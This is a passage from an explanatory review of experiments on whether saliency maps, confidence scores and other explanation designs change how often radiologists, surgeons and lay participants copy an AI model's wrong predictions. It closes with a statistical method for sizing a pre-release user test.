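Most people can't tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog, so highlighting the dog's face does little to help them check the model's label. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like and should be better able to reject a wrong label. Experience seems to help, but in two experiments on mammograms even the most experienced radiologists followed some wrong advice. The effect of adding a map is less clear. One mammography experiment found no difference with heatmaps, but in another, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps.

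### How much experience helps

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which let the researchers choose when it would be wrong. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which the lowest categories mean a normal or harmless result and category 5 means that cancer is very likely. They first rated ten mammograms with correct suggestions, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions.

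The last column of the table combines the two rates in the proportions of the main test, 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Correct ratings, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

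The suggestions were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced group matched that accuracy. The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated an average of between two and three, and very experienced radiologists between five and six. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high.

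Some of this difference may reflect skill at reading mammograms more than trust in AI. Experienced radiologists would probably rate more mammograms correctly on their own, so they more often have a good reason to reject a wrong suggestion.

These figures don't measure how many mistakes the suggestions caused, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not AI with no AI. Some radiologists would have rated the same mammograms wrongly without help, and some wrong ratings may not have matched the suggestion. The ten right suggestions at the start may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

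The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of saliency maps. Captions in the study's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), describe an interface that displayed the AI's results as a heatmap, which could be turned off. The results therefore can't serve as a baseline for how doctors respond to wrong advice without maps.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used a better baseline, because the same nine readers assessed the same brain scans with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, such as an artery that splits in two and joins up again. The table shows how often readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating, meaning that they saw nothing remarkable.

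| Readers | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 23.3% (7 of 30) |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (18 of 30) | 46.7% (14 of 30) |
| Very experienced | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 63.3% (19 of 30) |

Without AI, the very experienced readers were no more likely than the beginners to call these scans unremarkable. They did better only when the AI made a false mark, so here experience seems to have protected them against the advice, not just made them more accurate to begin with. However, the nine readers were split into three groups of about three people each, and 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect on the most experienced.

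Each mark in the study is both the prediction and the highlight, as the cues were in older research on visual search. The study therefore can't show what a heatmap would add to a prediction that readers already had.

Like expertise in X-rays, knowledge of AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect doctors from a model's mistakes. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' results for machine-learning researchers.

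### Heatmaps that made no detectable difference

Dratsch and two other researchers from the mammography experiment also worked on an experiment that varied the explanation. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists assessed 15 mammography examinations and rated each breast separately, so each radiologist gave 30 ratings. The AI was again fake. Eight of its 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one BI-RADS category and two by two categories.

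The experiment had two parts. In the part about explanations, the researchers randomly assigned radiologists to one of three groups:

- The control group could see only the AI's suggestion.
- The heatmap group could also open a heatmap with suspicious areas in red.
- The full-explanation group could open the heatmap and a bar chart of how features such as the patient's age and the shape of a mass had supposedly influenced the suggestion.

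In the other part, everyone had both explanations, and some radiologists first watched videos about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both.

Across the two parts, radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. In the 16% of examinations where they never opened the suggestion, 61% of their ratings were correct. That is far above 28%, which suggests that wrong suggestions caused many of the mistakes, although radiologists may have skipped the AI mainly on cases they found clear.

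Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic errors between the three explanation groups. Radiologists did open the heatmaps, in 83% of the cases where one was available, and the most common sequence was to look at the heatmap first and the suggestion second. They viewed the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases.

The null result is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers seem to have measured errors. They defined a radiologist's error as the distance between the rating and the true category. When they compared radiologists with more and less experience of AI, the average errors were 0.06 and 0.05 categories. But 36% of ratings were wrong by one category or more, so the average would be at least 0.36 if every mistake counted as a positive distance. The researchers must have counted ratings that were too high as positive and ratings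 that were too low as negative, so that they cancelled out.

For example, if a radiologist copies one suggestion that is one category too high and another that is one category too low, the average error is zero, the same as for someone who rated both correctly. The researchers had balanced the wrong suggestions in this way, with four too high and four too low, so a radiologist who copied all eight would also average zero. If Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also compared the explanation groups by average error, the comparison could hardly have detected a change in copying. The same problem may affect their finding that experience with mammography made no significant difference.

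The sample was also small for this question. If the seven groups in the two parts were about equal in size, each had about 13 radiologists, who together saw about 105 wrong suggestions. With groups of that size, heatmaps could have raised or lowered the share of correct ratings on those cases by up to about 12 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps to mark the area most likely to be abnormal, so they didn't come from a model either. They were probably more plausible than many computed maps, but they couldn't be faithful because there was no model for them to reflect.

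### Heatmaps that came with fewer copied errors

In a 2026 experiment, Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan found a large benefit with real Grad-CAM heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammography examinations three times, at least a month apart. They worked alone the first time, with an AI's recommendations the second time, and with both the recommendations and heatmaps the third time.

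The researchers secretly moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. On half of these examinations, radiologists saw the advice before deciding. On the other half, they gave their own reading first and could then revise it.

| What the researchers counted | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice that came first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
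| Changed a correct reading to match wrong advice | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The second row is strong evidence that the advice caused mistakes, because these radiologists had already given the correct answer. It matches the stricter definition of overreliance. The first row may include some radiologists who would have chosen the same wrong category without the advice.

Experience helped here too, but didn't prevent every error. When the advice came first and without a heatmap, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. With heatmaps, the rate for the least experienced fell to 20.0%, while the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases. Each experience level had only two radiologists, so these differences may partly reflect individual habits.

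If the heatmaps caused the improvement, their effect was the opposite of what the general claim about saliency maps predicts. But they may not have caused all of it, because the heatmap phase always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same examinations twice. A month's break makes individual images harder to remember, but it doesn't erase what people have learned about the task or the AI's tendencies. A better design would have given half the radiologists the heatmaps in the second phase and the other half in the third.

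The way the researchers created the errors may also have made the heatmaps unusually helpful. They altered the recommendations, but the heatmaps presumably still reflected the AI's original output. If the AI correctly put a mass in category 4 and the researchers changed this to 3, the heatmap would still show the evidence for 4, and a radiologist might notice that it didn't fit the milder category. When a model makes a real mistake, the heatmap shows the evidence behind the wrong answer. The planted errors also fell on examinations that may have been easy for the AI, whereas a model's own errors are more likely to fall on ambiguous images, which doctors find hard too.

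The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Based on the raw counts for advice that came first, the odds of following wrong advice fell by about 62%. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, estimated a reduction of 44% (95% interval 29% to 56%), which would still be substantial.

On the unaltered examinations, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with advice and heatmaps and 86.2% when they read alone, so the heatmaps don't seem to have made them reject advice indiscriminately. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the advice. The heatmaps could have made the radiologists somewhat more sceptical of good advice even though their accuracy was higher with both.

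The rates in the table aren't estimates for ordinary screening, because half the examinations in the experiment were malignant and 30% of the recommendations had been altered. AuntMinnieEurope notes that a deployed system would make far fewer errors. Sánchez summarises the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. AI support can therefore improve screening overall even if radiologists copy some of its errors.

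The two mammography experiments with and without heatmaps contradict each other less than their headline results suggest. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues may have used a measure that couldn't detect the effect, while Pesapane and colleagues used a design that may have exaggerated it. Neither experiment found that heatmaps increased copying. The experiments also didn't compare easy-to-read heatmaps with harder ones, so they don't test whether easier explanations make the problem worse.

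### False alarms and false reassurance

A wrong AI suggestion can be a false alarm or a missed disease. In Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often when they were too low than when they were too high. Their rating was also too low in 73% of the cases where the AI's category was too low, compared with 58% for errors in the other direction.

The more recent *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) found serious harm from false reassurance. It compared readings with and without AI on 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI missed a cancer and 14 on which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

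The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. Readers fixated less often and looked for less time on the cancers that the AI had missed. They seem to have searched less thoroughly, not just deferred to the AI after looking at the cancer. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, reports much less change on false alarms, where the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without.

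A saliency map may help more with false alarms than with missed cancers. If the AI reports a tumour, a heatmap can show the radiologist where it is supposed to be, and an experienced radiologist may recognise a harmless cyst. If the AI misses a cancer, there may be no highlight to direct the radiologist to it. Qi and colleagues noted the same problem with object detectors.

This is an inference, since none of these studies compared a map's effect on false alarms with its effect on missed disease. The aneurysm study also shows that beginners can accept a false alarm even when a mark shows them exactly where to look. They can find the marked vessel but may not know that its shape is harmless.

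Whether doctors see the advice before or after their own assessment probably matters too. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists first assessed CT scans for lung nodules on their own, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers. They changed which nodules they reported in 27 of 140 assessments, and 23 of those changes added nodules. They rarely removed a nodule just because the AI hadn't reported it. They also changed the estimated probability of cancer 32 times, raising it in 24 of them.

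The experiment also found that the type of AI output didn't significantly affect the radiologists' assessments. Most changes in confidence were increases, including 75 of the 82 changes for the reported nodules. More confidence is welcome if the AI has confirmed a correct reading, but it would make a copied error harder for the radiologist to notice later.

### Why small gains in accuracy say little about copying

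In other specialties, researchers have often measured only whether maps make doctors more accurate overall. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction and 88.5% after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not significant.

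Those 35 surgeons made 875 readings in each step, so the prediction added about 46 correct answers and the map about 7. The map could have corrected 7 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 27 and caused 20, since both give a net gain of 7. Separate figures for right and wrong predictions would show whether any new mistakes were copied from the model.

The study also had no group that looked at each scan again without a map. Surgeons may correct a few mistakes whenever they get another chance to answer, so even the small gain might not come from the map.

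Non-specialists may gain more from highlighting than specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which internal medicine and emergency physicians read chest X-rays significantly more accurately with annotated AI advice, while radiologists improved only slightly. This is plausible, because radiologists are more likely to find the relevant area without help. The non-specialists may also be less able to tell when an annotation is wrong, as the inexperienced readers of brain scans were. Their gain in average accuracy is no reason to assume they would catch the AI's errors.

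### What surgeons think of saliency maps

Surgeons have different needs from radiologists because they may have to read a display while operating. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons about five ways to explain an AI that outlines anatomy during pituitary surgery, in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*. The operation takes place close to major blood vessels and nerves, so a misplaced outline could lead a surgeon to cut in a dangerous place.

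Each surgeon saw the same still image from an operation with five different displays:

- The certainty score gave a percentage for how sure the AI was about each structure.
- The certainty map used colours to show where the AI was more or less sure.
- The saliency map used colours to show which regions had mattered most to the AI.
- The scene similarity score gave a percentage for how closely the image resembled the AI's training images.
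- The nearest-neighbours display showed two similar training images.

The surgeons rated each display on five qualities, and higher ratings are better.

| Display | Average rating | Shows how accurate the prediction is | Useful for my goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.32 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Scene similarity score | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.49 |
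| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.38 |

Khan and colleagues describe the saliency map as the least effective technique overall by this rating. It was significantly worse than the two certainty displays, but not significantly worse than the scene similarity score or the nearest neighbours. The surgeons also ranked the five displays and put the saliency map fourth, ahead of the nearest neighbours. They didn't rank it significantly higher than the AI's outlines with no explanation.

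The surgeons' comments explain some of the dislike. One wrote, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others complained that the map emphasised the most obvious boundaries between structures, which surgeons can already see, and neglected the transitional areas, which are the most dangerous to operate in.

These opinions about mock-ups don't show whether surgeons would copy a model's errors. The researchers coloured the maps in an image editor, using made-up values they considered plausible, and the surgeons weren't asked to make any decisions with them. Everyone judged a single image, so a saliency map that highlighted different areas might have scored better. The researchers had also explained to the surgeons what each display was meant to convey. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that people can be satisfied or dissatisfied with an explanation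 they only partly understand.

Doctors in other fields have been more positive. The systematic review of medical imaging describes a survey of 97 clinicians who found Grad-CAM maps easy to understand and trusted them. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used a simulated AI to judge how far lung cancer had spread. They were more willing to adopt the AI when it came with any of three types of explanation, including one that showed which parts of the input mattered, and they considered the explanations useful for confirming or challenging its recommendations. But Kayser and colleagues' results for written explanations showed that liking an explanation doesn't mean catching more errors with it.

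## Which design choices might reduce copying

The best way to reduce copying would probably be a display that exposes each mistake, like the red path that crossed a maze wall, but few image tasks allow one. Designers can still change when a saliency map appears, what appears beside it, and what people learn before using it. Researchers have tested most of these changes with other kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words or bar charts for a loan application, but they have rarely measured how often people accept wrong predictions when the changes are used with saliency maps.

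### Answering first, or waiting for the advice

A viewer who sees the model's label and the saliency map immediately can accept the label without examining the photograph. To prevent this, the screen can show only the photograph until the viewer gives an answer, a delay passes, or the viewer clicks a button. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they push people to think at the moment of deciding. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same reason. Delaying the map would also let people search the whole picture before the highlighting draws them to one part of it.

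Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three versions, though not with saliency maps. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options, then a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested substitutes, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

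The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace. The last row is an estimate from the first two rows, given that the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

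Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance, from 64% to 48%. But much of the harm remained. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing found the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, because people lost an estimated 5 points on the meals where the AI was right, which were three times as common. For the complete decision, including the substitute, agreement with wrong suggestions fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

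The three versions did not differ significantly, but they have different drawbacks. The 30-second delay would add 50 minutes to every 100 cases. Answering first takes about as long as doing the task alone, so it removes much of the time an AI could save. A button adds almost no time, but people can click it immediately.

The errors in this experiment were also fairly easy to catch. Anyone who looked at the plate could notice if the AI's list left out the rice. A delay gives people time to use what they know, but it won't teach them how to tell a malamute from an Eskimo dog.

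Having people answer before they see the AI's advice may not be enough to prevent copying, even among experts. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists without heatmaps followed wrong advice almost as often when they answered first as when they saw the advice first, although the two rates measure slightly different things.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether cognitive forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who scored high on this trait and from 50% to 37% among those who scored low, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Because the groups were small and the two reductions were similar, the trait may not affect how much cognitive forcing helps.

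### Showing how confident the model is

A confidence score is a percentage beside the label that estimates how likely the label is to be right. It gives people a reason to check some cases more carefully than others, which a heatmap rarely does. This works only if the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of predictions scored at 80% are correct.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person made a prediction, then chose between it and the model's. When the model's confidence score was above 80%, people who saw the score chose the model's prediction more often than people who didn't. Below 80%, showing the score made little difference.

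Following the model more selectively did not make people's final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low. Rejecting an uncertain prediction therefore often meant replacing it with a worse guess. In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how each fact had contributed to the prediction instead of the model's confidence score. They didn't follow the model more when it was more confident, but the sample is too small to show much.

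A confidence score can also make some errors more convincing. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) gave 272 people a similar income task, some without AI and some with different information about an AI's predictions. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 main cases, which the researchers chose so that its confidence was low on four and high on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, those who also saw the confidence scores followed wrong predictions less often when confidence was low and more often when it was high.

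The effect on copying therefore depends on how many of a model's errors come with low confidence. If $s$ is that share, $a$ is the fall in acceptance for low-confidence errors and $b$ is the rise for high-confidence ones, then

$$\text{change in overreliance} = (1 - s)\,b - s\,a$$

Suppose the scores lower acceptance by 20 points for low-confidence errors and raise it by 10 points for other errors. Overreliance then falls by 5 points if half the errors have low confidence, but rises by 2.5 points if only a quarter do. A development team can measure this share, $s$, from the model's past errors before deciding whether to show the scores.

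In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the scores were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the predictions and 78.0% for those without AI. They also followed correct predictions more often. However, everyone learned after each decision whether it was right, which users of a real system seldom do.

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people decided on loan or job applications. All 242 participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence score. Some also saw how much each detail of the application had affected the prediction, which is the closest equivalent of a saliency map for data in a table. Others saw a more general description of how the model decides.

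When the AI was right, the explanation of the individual case improved accuracy. The paper's coefficients imply an increase from about 73% to 81% when confidence was high, and from about 49% to 59% when it was low.

For wrong predictions with low confidence, the effect of explaining the individual case depended on people's need for cognition. The explanation reduced copying from about 28% to 11% among people who scored low and increased it from 17% to about 24% among those who scored high. These percentages don't match the paper's table of coefficients, which implies a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for job applications. The directions agree, but the levels differ so much that neither set is a good guide to how often people copied.

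Cau and Spano conclude that explanations should adapt to the user's personality. That seems premature, because the analysis of copying used only 133 decisions and the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.041). The analysis also left out wrong predictions with high confidence, the ones a confidence score makes more convincing. No participant saw the confidence score without an explanation, so the study can't show what effect adding an explanation to the score has.

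*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) gives one reason to show both confidence information and explanations. In its salary task with 112 people, confidence information was enough to improve accuracy, while explanations improved people's understanding of the model. A team that only wants better decisions might therefore show the confidence score without an explanation.

According to Müller, adding saliency maps to confidence scores improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others, and sometimes did harm. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, everyone saw the network's confidence, yet one kind of map still led people to accept more wrong dog breeds. In the digit experiment by Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, confidence scores helped people match their agreement to the AI's confidence, but maps did not.

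### Maps for rival labels

A saliency map usually shows only the evidence for the predicted label. Designers can make the display less one-sided by adding a second map for the label with the next-highest score. If a network gives "malamute" 55% and "Eskimo dog" 40%, the viewer sees both labels, each with its own heatmap. The second map is easy to compute with Grad-CAM but would be useless with guided backpropagation, whose maps barely change with the class.

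Researchers have shown people saliency maps for several predictions at once, but not in a way that measures copying. In the closest example, Kim and colleagues had people choose between four unnamed predictions by their explanations. Müller reports that people did no better than chance with some combinations of attribution method and AI accuracy. The task had no version with a single map, so the result doesn't show whether extra maps would make people reject more wrong labels.

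In a 2021 experiment, Shitole and colleagues used a tree of maps of the same image to show how the network's confidence changed with different parts of the image. According to Müller, people with these trees were better than people with ordinary maps at predicting which areas affected the network. This task tested their understanding of the network, so the result doesn't show that they would name the object more accurately.

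Two ordinary heatmaps may also look almost the same, as the maps for the two fox species did. A map of the difference between the labels could help with this. Because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map becomes

$$\alpha_k^{\text{difference}} = \alpha_k^{\text{malamute}} - \alpha_k^{\text{Eskimo dog}}$$

Suppose "thick fur" has a weight of 0.5 for both breeds, while "curled tail" has 0.4 for the malamute and 0.1 for the Eskimo dog. Subtracting the Eskimo dog's weights from the malamute's leaves 0 for the fur and 0.3 for the tail. The map would then highlight the part that separates the two labels, though it wouldn't show what about the tail matters. This proposal needs a user test.

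Rival maps take longer to study and could make people doubt correct labels. Some evidence of such doubt comes from an experiment with text by Palod and colleagues. People who read arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones, than people who read only an argument for it. Both differences could be due to chance.

Showing saliency maps for a model's top two answers can also leave out the right answer. If a photograph shows a husky and the two maps are for "malamute" and "Eskimo dog", comparing them may only make people more certain of a wrong breed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found no meaningful gain from showing people a model's top two answers without maps, which also suggests that offering a second answer is not enough.

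### Similar examples and named concepts

A heatmap over a dog's face shows which area the network used but not which features it detected there. Designers can add this information by showing similar training photographs or named concepts, such as "pointed ears", with a score for each.

The choice of examples probably matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues showed people only photographs of the predicted class, so all the examples supported the network's answer. This reduced copying for everyday objects but increased it for dogs.

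Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used a less one-sided display that showed two similar training examples, each with the AI's prediction and the true label. If the AI had misjudged one, people could see that it was unreliable on cases of this kind. With photographs, the display might show an Eskimo dog that the network had mistaken for a malamute.

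Chen and colleagues asked 26 participants to think aloud while they worked on two tasks, one with tables of facts and one with text. Explanations that showed examples reduced overreliance on the AI, while explanations that scored individual features increased it. With the examples, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The researchers suggest that the examples interfered less with people's own judgement and gave them more context for it.

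This is promising but preliminary, because the sample was small and 42% of participants considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI. Thinking aloud may also have made people pay more attention than usual, as the researchers acknowledge, so part of the benefit may resemble that of cognitive forcing. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature explanations at helping people rely on an AI appropriately.

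Müller found six publications that supplemented saliency maps with information about what the AI had recognised. Some added similar images or scores for named concepts, and one generated a picture of the concept and merged it into the photograph. In all six, people did better with the added information than with plain maps.

None of the six shows that people copy fewer errors. Müller classifies five of them as AI-focused, with tasks such as predicting the AI's output or reporting that it relied on an irrelevant feature. In the sixth, people tried to sort pictures of similar birds into the same groups as the AI did. Publication bias may also make such additions look better than they are. In about half of the publications in the review, researchers used the user study to evaluate a technical innovation, and they have more reason to publish one that worked.

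Replacing the saliency map with examples may make it harder to catch the AI's mistakes on familiar images. Müller describes a 2021 study by Yang and colleagues in which examples helped more when the AI was right about unfamiliar images, and maps helped more when it was wrong about familiar ones. A team that wants to catch errors might therefore keep the map and add examples.

The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues comes closest to testing such a combination on wrong predictions. One display combined a map with a written explanation of what the AI had supposedly found. Adding the map to the text seems to have helped, but adding the text to the map lowered acceptance of wrong suggestions by only about 1 point, and doctors took about 3.5 seconds longer per X-ray.

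### Training people on the model's mistakes

People may copy fewer errors if they have already seen how the model fails. In a training session, they could study past predictions with their saliency maps, judge whether each prediction was right, and then see the answer. The training adds nothing to the screen during later work, but people have to remember what they learned and recognise when it applies.

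He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested training of this kind with highlighted text. Their 234 participants decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. They answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with LIME's ten most important words highlighted, and could change their answer. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after, and the advice was wrong on two in each set.

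In between, three of the four groups did eight debugging exercises. They corrected highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the advice was right, then received feedback on both. This training was meant to teach people that both the advice and the highlights can be wrong. The fourth group, a control, judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

It did not work. These are the averages for the trained groups:

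| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 67% | 63% |
| Own correct answer kept, advice wrong | 64% | 61% |
| Correct advice adopted, own answer wrong | 38% | 30% |

People became no better at resisting wrong advice and seem to have become more reluctant to accept correct advice. The fall in accuracy was significant, but the changes did not differ significantly between the trained groups and the control group, so tiredness or a harder second set of reviews could explain some of the decline. Participants also found the exercises mentally demanding.

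He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. The choice of exercises may have contributed, since the AI's advice was wrong in half of them but in only a fifth of the test reviews. Even before the training, participants thought the AI was right only about six times in ten. A better training session might keep errors as rare as they are in practice, or state clearly that it shows more of them than usual.

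The feedback may also have taught people the wrong thing. Much of it was about individual words, for example that "Hotel" should count as neutral, and didn't help much in recognizing which kinds of review the AI tends to misjudge. Training people to spot a specific error, such as a network mistaking any dog on snow for a husky, might work better, because a saliency map can show the pattern when it recurs. The study didn't test this.

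Another approach is to teach people the subject instead of the model's weaknesses. Müller found that maps consistently helped when novices received them as feedback while learning to tell similar categories apart, and the novices were more accurate in a later test. Such training could help people who can't reject a wrong breed because they don't know the breeds, but these experiments didn't measure how people respond to wrong advice.

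Designers can also display warnings about an AI's known weaknesses, so that people don't have to remember them. For one group, Behzad and colleagues trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes and displayed the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each prediction. As with confidence scores, low figures made people follow wrong predictions less often, and misleadingly high figures made them do so more often. The accuracy figures did slightly better than confidence scores in both cases, but the differences weren't significant. Ray and colleagues' error maps apply a similar idea to images.

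### A test to run before release

None of these results is close enough to a particular product to show whether its saliency maps will increase copying. A development team can test this by showing people the model's wrong predictions with and without the map and comparing how often people accept those predictions.

The team should randomly assign people like the intended users to two groups. Both groups see the same images, predicted labels and confidence scores, but only one sees the map. If the product will ask users for their own answer first, the test should ask both groups for theirs first too. The test should use mistakes the model really made, because a map can reveal that researchers altered a prediction. Experts should also check the reference labels beforehand, so that the test doesn't count a reasonable answer as a copied error.

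Most of the predictions in the test should be correct, as they would be in real use. The team can then see whether the map also changes how often people accept correct predictions, and calculate sensitivity and response bias.

To choose the sample size, the team has to decide how large an increase it wants to detect. If $p_1$ is the overreliance without the map and $p_2$ the overreliance with it, the number of judgements of wrong predictions that each group needs is approximately

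$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \left[ p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2) \right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two $z$ values come from the normal curve. The first is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the map has no effect. The second is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an increase of the chosen size. For a rise from 40% to 50%, this gives

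$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.24 + 0.25)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

Each group therefore needs about 385 judgements of wrong predictions, not counting judgements of correct ones. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% would take about 1,530 per group.

The formula assumes that all judgements are independent, which is true only if each person judges one wrong prediction. Several judgements from the same person are usually alike, because some people accept almost everything and others are sceptical. If each person judges $m$ wrong predictions and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person, the team should multiply the total by

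$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

The table shows the result for a correlation of 0.2, an invented value that a small pilot study could replace with a real one.

| Wrong predictions per person | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 693 | 139 |
| 10 | 1,078 | 108 |
| 20 | 1,848 | 93 |

A study needs many fewer participants if each person sees five wrong predictions instead of one, but going from ten to twenty saves only 15 participants per group. Showing more errors also makes sessions longer, which tires people. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, a person has to judge 50 predictions to see ten errors. The errors should also be varied, because the team would learn little about other photographs from a thousand judgements of the same five.

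A study with enough participants can still collect too few judgements of wrong predictions. He and colleagues calculated that they needed 230 participants to detect a moderate difference between their four groups. But each participant saw only two wrong suggestions before the training and two after it, and the measure of resisting wrong advice counted only cases where the participant's first answer was correct.

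A map may increase copying even if a test finds no significant increase. If both groups accept 40% of wrong predictions, and each gives 385 independent judgements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points lower to 7 points higher with the map. The team should decide in advance what increase it would tolerate, and release the map only if the whole interval lies below that. The same test can compare two versions of a display, for example to check whether renaming the maps, as Pafla and colleagues advise, changes how often people accept errors.

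### Why ratings and map scores can't replace the test

Asking people whether they like the maps is much easier than measuring how often they copy errors, but someone who has just copied an error usually doesn't know it, so the mistake doesn't lower their rating. When the AI's suggestions were wrong, people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Those who trusted the AI more also accepted more of the wrong ingredients it suggested. A team that picks the highest-rated display could therefore pick the one that causes the most copying.

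Asking people to predict the model's output can't replace testing them on their own decisions, because the results are likely to be too optimistic. Buçinca and colleagues argue that prediction tasks make people pay attention to the AI and its explanation, much as cognitive forcing does. People making their own decisions may barely look at the explanation.

Automatic scores are limited in a different way, since they don't involve a person's decision. Even a map for a wrong label can score well. Müller reports that scores of faithfulness and of similarity to the areas people select both typically diverge from the results of user studies. Automatic scores are still useful for discarding poor attribution methods before a team pays for a user test, such as methods that produce the same map whichever label they are supposed to explain.
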